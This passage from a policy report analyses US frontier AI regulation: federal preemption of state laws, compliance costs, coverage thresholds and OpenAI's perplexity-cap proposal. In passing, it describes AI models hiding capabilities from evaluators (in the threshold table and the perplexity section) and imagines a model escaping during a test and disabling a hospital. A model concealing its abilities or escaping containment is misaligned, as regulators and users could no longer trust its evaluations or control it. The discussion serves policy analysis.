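If federal law sets only a floor, the state's 24-hour deadline should stand, because a company that reports within a day also meets the 72-hour deadline. The audit rule is a little harder to judge. The state would argue that an auditor the developer can't choose is more independent, and therefore more protective. The developer might reply that giving another auditor access to model weights makes theft more likely, so the rule protects people less. The state has the better argument if its auditor works on the developer's premises and copies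 nothing. But the final text should specify who decides which law is more protective, or developers will take these disputes to court.

### Problems in the July wording

The word "new" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal act or obligations that states adopt after it passes. Under the second reading, SB 53 would survive because California enacted it in 2025. A court would probably reject that reading, because the clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws and the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. A sentence in the bill defining "new" would settle the question more reliably than a summary.

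The clause also restricts state duties that the federal bill doesn't replace, because it protects every company that builds an AI model. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, and most apply only to large ones. Alder, the invented company with $8 billion to spend and $30 million in revenue, would not have to write a safety framework under federal law, and no state could require one. The same would be true of the developer of a dangerous model trained with only 10^25 operations. A clause that displaced state law only for developers with equivalent federal duties would avoid this.

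In another respect, the clause may be too narrow for its supporters. It covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but it doesn't clearly cover a ban on releasing a model that exceeds a set level of danger, or a duty to build a shutdown mechanism. California might be able to ban a model but not to require its developer to publish its tests. The state would struggle to enforce such a ban because it could not demand access to the model to assess it. Developers would also argue implied preemption, as Honda did. The clause would probably preempt California's November recommendations for independent testing and wider incident reporting, but the recommended shutdown powers and cap on recursive self-improvement might survive.

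Timing is a more immediate problem. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill would override state laws at once, while its market for private assessments would take years to develop. For at least the first year, California could not enforce its framework requirement, and the federal one would not yet apply. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

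### Bullock's argument and the sponsors' reply

Charlie Bullock's case against the June draft is useful because Bullock does not oppose federal action. Bullock would accept states giving up their laws on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reports in exchange for strong federal laws on the same subjects, but argues that the draft took much more from the states than that.

Which state laws the federal proposal would override depends on the phrase "specifically regulating." No earlier preemption statute used those words, so courts would have to work out their meaning. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with California's ban on selling certain pork. Under that approach, a law would regulate development if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it trains a model, even if the legislature had described the law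 as a rule about chatbots.

On that reading, the draft would have displaced several laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Bullock's list includes Texas's ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material, California's rule on disclosing training data, and Colorado's new AI law. The draft might also have displaced laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, such as Idaho's. Bullock was more worried about losing laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed it.

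The sponsors had answered much of this in advance. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the three frontier safety laws as "federalized" rather than preempted. State attorneys general could still enforce the national standard, and product liability suits and general laws on privacy, civil rights and child sexual abuse material would remain. The three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject.

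The point about enforcement is a good reply, because a state official could have kept suing developers. But a state whose law was "federalized" would still have lost it. Roll Call pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a state law and preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also suggested that all three laws could be preempted. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the California and Illinois laws, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' account.

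The reply also doesn't answer Bullock's point about Texas. A general ban on possessing abuse material would survive, but Texas wrote its rule specifically for people who develop AI systems. A three-year limit is better than none, but the federal override would still have covered exactly the years Bullock was worried about. The draft's requirement to hire an IVO would have expired after three years too, so Congress would have had to renew the main federal safeguard at the same time.

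The sponsors conceded much of the argument in July by limiting the preemption clause to catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because it preempted too much, then endorsed the bill, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The July clause is close in subject matter to Bullock's one-to-one trade, but it has no expiry date, which makes his concern about future laws more serious.

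### Is there a patchwork?

State frontier safety laws don't form much of the "patchwork of state regulations" that Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The three laws share most of their wording, and where they differ, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. A report within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York should be detailed enough for the other two states. Illinois's audit is an extra expense, but it doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

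The large figures cited in this debate mostly concern AI laws other than frontier safety laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. At most two of those enacted were frontier safety laws. CCIA also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

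Even if the estimate were right, the July bill could achieve only a small part of the saving, because it would leave most of those other laws in place. It would do little to help a company worried about fifty different rules on chatbots or hiring software.

The patchwork argument is stronger when applied to future state laws. California and New York are each considering minimum standards, which may not match. If ten states each picked an auditor, a developer might have to open its most sensitive systems to ten teams, each using different methods and adding to the risk of a leak. If two states required incompatible tests before release, a developer could no longer satisfy both by following the stricter rule.

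States could avoid some duplication by accepting one another's audits, much as all three already allow certain federal standards to replace their own. Congress could also limit what states can require on a few practical matters, such as the form for reporting an incident and the number of auditors with access to model weights, while leaving states free to demand safer conduct and act on new dangers. That would remove most of the pointless duplication.

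### National security and the rest of the country

A better argument for federal law is that frontier AI safety is partly a national security problem. Bullock argues that federal agencies have far more resources and experience with complex regulation than any state, and that expertise takes too long to build once an emergency has begun. Illinois's act, for example, gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors will have to work from vague statutory terms. These are reasons to create a competent federal regulator, but they don't justify stopping Illinois from requiring audits before that regulator exists.

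Supporters of preemption also make a democratic argument. Developers offer the same models everywhere, so a strict California law can affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. This argument is weak against SB 53, because Ohioans lose nothing when a company publishes its safety tests. It is much stronger against a state cap on recursive self-improvement. If California slowed American AI development by a year, the whole country would bear the military and economic consequences. Congress should make a decision of that size, though it has so far declined to do so.

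States can point out that three of them enacted frontier safety laws within ten months, each somewhat different from the last, and that the federal drafters borrowed from those laws. If Congress had passed a moratorium in July 2025, none of the three laws could have operated, and Congress would have had much less to copy.

Some state legislators in both parties want to keep that freedom. In June, 203 of them (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned against restricting legislators while the technology was moving so quickly.

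State power matters most if Congress passes a weak law. Suppose a federal law requires only a published framework, and in 2029 a model escapes during a test and disables a hospital. A state could require better containment within months if the federal law were a floor, but would have to wait for Congress if it were a ceiling, and Congress has not passed a frontier safety law in three years of trying. A weak floor would do much less harm than a weak ceiling, so the November version is the better choice while so much about the federal regulator remains uncertain.

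### Challenges that state laws face anyway

Even without preemption, developers could challenge state laws under the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Under a 1970 test, a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

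This challenge would probably fail against the existing state laws. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. California won that case but lost the 2012 pig case largely because Congress had barred states from adding to federal rules for slaughterhouses but not for pig farms. The state frontier AI laws also treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and several of the companies that SB 53 burdens are Californian.

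A state law would be harder to defend in court if it regulated work done entirely elsewhere, such as automated research in a Texas data center on a model that nobody in the regulating state could use. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly allowing stricter state laws, just as it expressly allowed state insurance regulation in 1945. A carefully written federal floor could therefore protect state laws from this kind of lawsuit as well as leave them in place.

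The First Amendment is a more serious threat to disclosure laws because it limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are more willing to let states require factual, uncontroversial information about a product, such as a warning label, as long as the requirement isn't too burdensome.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the limits of that room. One blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. In both cases, the court objected that the state was making companies express views on contested questions about speech.

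A developer could argue that SB 53 does something similar by requiring it to state its opinion of catastrophic risk. California would answer that the act concerns weapons, hacking and loss of control rather than controversial speech, and that a company can describe its own tests factually. California has the better case, especially for incident reports and test results. A rule that made a company publish its opinion on whether a model's benefits justify its dangers would be easier to challenge.

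Preempting state disclosure rules with federal ones wouldn't prevent First Amendment challenges, because the amendment binds Congress too. A developer could bring much the same challenge against the FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish transparency reports. Rules about conduct, such as securing model weights or monitoring a test, carry less of this risk because they don't require the company to say anything.

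## What do binding rules cost in innovation?

A judge deciding whether a law burdens trade or speech too heavily will ask how much compliance costs. Legislators face the same question, but much of their concern is about innovation that never happens, which is hard to measure.

### Five kinds of cost

Binding rules can hold back innovation in five ways. Developers spend money on staff and paperwork, release models later, and drop research that the law makes slow or risky. Some companies never enter the market, and foreign rivals that don't face the rules may catch up. The table shows a rough judgment of how much each kind of rule contributes to each effect.

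| Rule | Staff and paperwork | Delay before release | Research not done | Companies kept out | Gain for foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework and incident reports | Low | Almost none | Little | Few | Little |
| Yearly compliance audit | Moderate | Almost none | Little | Few | Little |
| IVO assessment | High | Some, if the developer fixes what the IVO finds | Some | Few, if only the largest must have one | Little |
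| Duty of care | Moderate | Varies with the danger | Some, especially on open models | Some | Some |
| Approval before release | High | Weeks or months | Some | More | Moderate |
| Approval before training, or a cap | High | Months or longer | Most | Most | Largest |

Paperwork is the most visible cost and probably the least important for a frontier developer. If Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue over three years, hired 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year, or less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. If a new model would earn Cedar an extra $20 million a day, the company would lose $60 million from a three-day delay, more than it would spend on the compliance staff in a year.

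A team of 20 at the same salaries would cost Birch $10 million a year. That is about 7.5 percent of its revenue, which totals $400 million over three years, but only 2 percent of its AI spending. Smaller companies bear a heavier burden because much of the work, such as writing a framework, costs about the same regardless of a company's revenue.

Even these invented figures probably overstate what the state laws add to developers' costs, because leading developers already tested their models and published system cards.

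A rule can discourage research without forbidding it. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that an early version of SB 1047 would have made developers certify a model's future performance, under penalty of perjury, before training it. A cautious company might have dropped an unusual experiment because it couldn't predict the result. Legislators later removed the perjury penalty, and SB 53 doesn't require such a certification.

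### Evidence from other industries

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French companies near the size at which many extra labor rules begin to apply. When demand for their exports grew, patenting by companies just below that size responded much less than patenting by others, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The loss was in small improvements, not in more radical inventions.

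A French manufacturer can stay just below a staffing limit for years and still stay in business, but a frontier developer that held down its revenue or computing to stay below a threshold would fall behind its rivals. The French result is therefore more relevant to a smaller AI company deciding whether to train its first model above 10^26 operations. Such a company might train a slightly smaller model to avoid the law.

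Approval rules can also delay new kinds of products. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that American regulators took longer to approve the first medical device of its kind than the similar devices that followed, and that small companies were less likely to introduce the first one. Technical novelty didn't seem to explain the delay. Regulators had not settled what evidence to ask for, and approvals became faster once they published objective criteria.

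Stern's result applies fairly well to a licensing system for frontier models. The first developer to submit a model with a new ability would spend months helping officials work out how to test it, and its rivals would benefit from that work. The developers are large enough to survive the delay, but the leader would lose part of its reward for being first. Congress could reduce the problem by making officials publish their tests before anyone needs approval. The result has little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't require approval.

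Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shows how a rule that reaches almost everyone can reduce innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues tracked apps in Google's store before and after the law took effect in 2018. Many apps disappeared, and developers launched far fewer new ones. Some of the lost apps may have collected data without justification, which the law was meant to stop, but the economists still estimated a substantial loss to consumers.

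Many of those app developers were small companies or hobbyists with little revenue, so even a modest legal cost could make them give up. Having to publish a framework will not put OpenAI out of business. The study is a better warning about California's November recommendations, because if the legislature applied them to "all AI companies," thousands of small ones would be in much the same position as the app developers.

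None of the three studies compares the lost innovation with the harm that the rules prevented.

### The European comparison

The closest comparison for American frontier laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement scheduled to start a year later. The strictest duties cover models classified as posing *systemic risk*. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, or about $200 million for Cedar.

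The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). European officials can also designate a smaller model they consider dangerous. CSIS concluded that European rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. If rules of this kind drove developers away, the effect should appear in Europe first.

So far, the main developers have mostly adapted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's act, and OpenAI wrote one framework to satisfy both Europe and California. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move American regulation closer to the EU's act. A company that already complies in Europe should therefore have less new work under the American laws.

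Some AI products have reached European customers late or not at all, but not necessarily because of the AI Act. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold from Europe a Llama model that handled both images and text, saying European regulation was unpredictable. The act's duties for such models had not yet begun, and Meta was in a dispute with privacy regulators over training data. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Fable for more than two weeks because of a U.S. government order.

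The evidence on compliance is also mixed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The company had not said whether it had told European officials about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributed the gaps at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the act covers.

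This weakens any claim that Europe has proved binding rules are cheap, because companies spend little on a duty they don't think applies to them. Vague wording can also shift the cost onto careful developers, who pay lawyers and report too much, while bolder ones report nothing.

### Where to draw the line

Legislators mostly protect small companies by exempting them, but drafters and critics often disagree about which companies are small. IBM and Meta argued that New York's original bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that the bill would cover only companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. Bores had the stronger argument, because a company that can spend that much on training can afford to write a safety framework.

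A threshold that protects the right companies when a law passes can protect the wrong ones a few years later. Any measure available for setting the threshold can go out of date, and developers can find ways around it.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the answer | How it goes stale | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Before training | Better algorithms need less computing | Train a small model on a large model's answers |
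| Revenue | Once it has sales | Ordinary companies grow past the line | Train first and sell later |
| Spending | As it pays the bills | Cheaper chips lower the cost of a dangerous model | Let an unaffiliated partner pay for the computing |
| Measured capability | Mostly after training | Models outgrow the tests | Test carelessly, or train the model to hide what it can do |

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to use because a developer can plan around it, but it doesn't measure danger. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold might eventually capture routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently.

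If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to work on each answer, which doesn't add to the computing counted as training.

Legislators first have to decide what the threshold is for. Sexton defines frontier models as the most capable ones at a given time, which suggests a threshold that rises as the industry improves. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may be far from the frontier. A rising threshold would exempt its developer from the law while the model was still dangerous, unless better defenses had reduced the danger. A fixed threshold would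 keep covering the old model, but also many newer ones that are no more dangerous than a search engine.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that defining frontier AI too broadly would put unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. The risk is real, but the harm depends on what the law requires. For a company wrongly covered, publishing a short report would be a nuisance, while waiting three months for a license could mean losing its market.

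Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but little about its models. Spending is a better way to identify a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to meet both revenue and spending thresholds before it moves up a tier. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, wants either one to be enough for the top tier. His proposal would cover a laboratory with $12 billion in spending and no sales, but it would also seem to cover a bank with $50 billion in revenue that trained a single model just above the computing threshold. Using spending alone for the top tier would correctly include the laboratory and exclude the bank.

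King also proposes letting the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold, and treating any model that scores high enough on an official set of benchmarks as a frontier model. The benchmark test would catch an efficient model that a computing threshold misses. However, a developer usually can't be sure of a model's score until training is well advanced, so the test can't do much about security during the early stages.

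Computing power and test results work best as measures when used in sequence. A law could use computing power to decide who must secure and test a model, then use the test results to decide who has heavier duties. Officials could add a dangerous small model to the stricter category or exempt a harmless large one. Europe already does part of this. Officials there can place a model below the computing threshold in the strict category, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there. This approach would also make a threshold set too low less burdensome, since a company that crossed it with a harmless model would have to do little beyond testing.

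### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist offered another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the fragments that actually came next, then

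loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If it gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and that the loss had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in ability, so a limit based on loss would have to be precise.

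Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the measure on November 30. They wanted laboratories to agree on capability limits and to exceed each one only after showing they had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They proposed an agreement between companies, though a legislature could use the same measure.

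Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as a measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. A METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it for that reason but doubted that it was exactly the right way to pace development.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies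 toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The companies also measure loss on different private code, so their scores aren't comparable.

Models can improve without improving their perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for closed models, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. This estimate is uncertain because companies facing a cap would work much harder on everything it didn't cover.

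A company could also make its model's score understate the model's abilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains one. Any auditor would notice this trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the company's training data and algorithms, and perhaps retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities.

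Larsen and colleagues, who think AI development should slow down, still support the proposal. They believe a third party could fairly easily create a shared test, which would answer Kaplan's point about comparability. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the cap, so progress could jump when the cap was lifted or one company broke it.

Perplexity would be safer as a trigger for testing than as a cap. If the score wrongly flagged a harmless model, the developer would spend a few weeks on tests. A cap would block that model, and would still allow a dangerous one whose abilities came from reinforcement learning. A law that used perplexity should therefore also require testing of the finished model.

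### Competition with China

Many opponents of frontier rules share Senator Ernst's fear that China would not slow down if the United States did. According to a repost by Currier (2026), Politico estimated in June that the United States had at most six to 12 months before China could compete with the newest American models. A delay of a few months matters when the lead is that short.

How much a review delay reduces that lead depends on whether the law lets a company train its next model during the review. An American company might train a new model every six months and face a 30-day review before each release. If it can start training the next model during the review, each model reaches customers a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it has to wait for approval before training again, each cycle takes seven months. In three years it would finish five models instead of six and fall about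 five months behind its old schedule, so a rival that began six months behind would nearly have caught up.

The China argument is therefore strong against requiring approval before training and against a U.S.-only cap on recursive self-improvement. It is much weaker against requiring a review before release, and it barely applies to incident reports, which don't delay anything.

Other rules could protect America's lead in AI. A duty to secure model weights would make it harder for foreign governments to catch up by stealing the results of billions of dollars of research. Officials can damage the lead without passing a law. After the June restrictions on Anthropic, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argued that other countries should build up their own AI industries and make it easy for businesses to switch away from American models. If they do, American companies will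 lose customers because of an order that had no public criteria.

*Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper (Koonin, 2026), makes a broader objection. It treats the use of AI within a country as feasible for government to regulate, but argues that structural constraints weaken the usual approaches when companies are developing more capable systems at the global frontier. Although an American law can't bind a laboratory in Beijing, it can require OpenAI to monitor its own agents.

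People can want both strict AI rules and a US lead over China. A May memo by Sexton, published by the center-left think tank Third Way, lists keeping an edge over China among the aims of good regulation. Three months later, in *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) called for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Some sceptics of AI regulation do not oppose the existing state laws. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report by John Bailey for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Bailey argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument supports SB 53 and weighs against fixed tests that models soon outgrow, but it does not weigh against a duty to keep model weights secure.

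Bronwyn Howell, writing for the same institute, is more doubtful. In September, Howell argued in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) that AI leaders should find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. An agreement between companies might be quicker than a law, and they could revise it as they learned. But the perplexity proposal shows how much they would still have to settle, including who checks the scores.

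*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models. A hospital knows more than OpenAI does about how a wrong answer could hurt its patients, which is a good reason to regulate medical uses too. But rules on use wouldn't necessarily be cheaper. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that they can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. If 10,000 businesses each spent $20,000 checking the same model for a flaw, they would spend $200 million on work that its developer could do once. Rules on hospitals or banks also wouldn't have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

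In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed regulation and hopes the threat of a presidential veto will lead to lighter rules. In an earlier post, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, provided it replaced state rules.

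The sceptics' strongest argument is about what happens after a law passes. Officials get blamed for disasters but rarely for delaying useful products, so an agency that begins with modest reviews has a reason to keep adding to them. Each addition would also be harder on newcomers than on large developers. Today, the price of chips and electricity keeps out far more would-be frontier developers than any law does, but that could change if training becomes much cheaper while approval stays expensive. An expiry date like the one in ARI's plan would at least force Congress to review the accumulated burden.

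### How rules could help innovation

A binding rule can make it easier to sell a product if buyers have a good reason to distrust the seller. The Federation of American Scientists argues that voluntary standards put public trust at risk because outsiders can't see how companies write the standards or whether they follow them. It cites a February 2026 Pew report in which 40 percent of Americans expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative. In the same report, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, so a law wouldn't win much trust unless officials enforced it well.

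Rules can also reduce uncertainty, as the published criteria did for medical devices. A company that knows in March which tests it must pass in September can schedule them alongside its other work. Anthropic had no such warning before the June directive. For a company planning to spend billions on its next model, a strict rule with known conditions may cost less than a mild one that officials apply unpredictably.

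Gene therapy supports a third argument, that preventing an accident can protect a whole field. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and the field lost much of its funding and enthusiasm for years, although leukemia cases in a later French trial also contributed. The researchers were already required to report those side effects, so a similar rule for AI would need someone to check that developers obey it.

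A rough calculation shows how large this benefit would have to be. If five companies each spent $50 million a year on compliance, the industry would pay $250 million a year. If a serious accident led Congress to freeze new releases for a year, and each company lost $20 million a day, together they would lose $36.5 billion. Counting only the companies' losses, the rules would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such a freeze by about 0.7 percentage points. Rules like SB 53, which fail to catch most near misses, would be less likely to lower the risk that much than rules that catch them.
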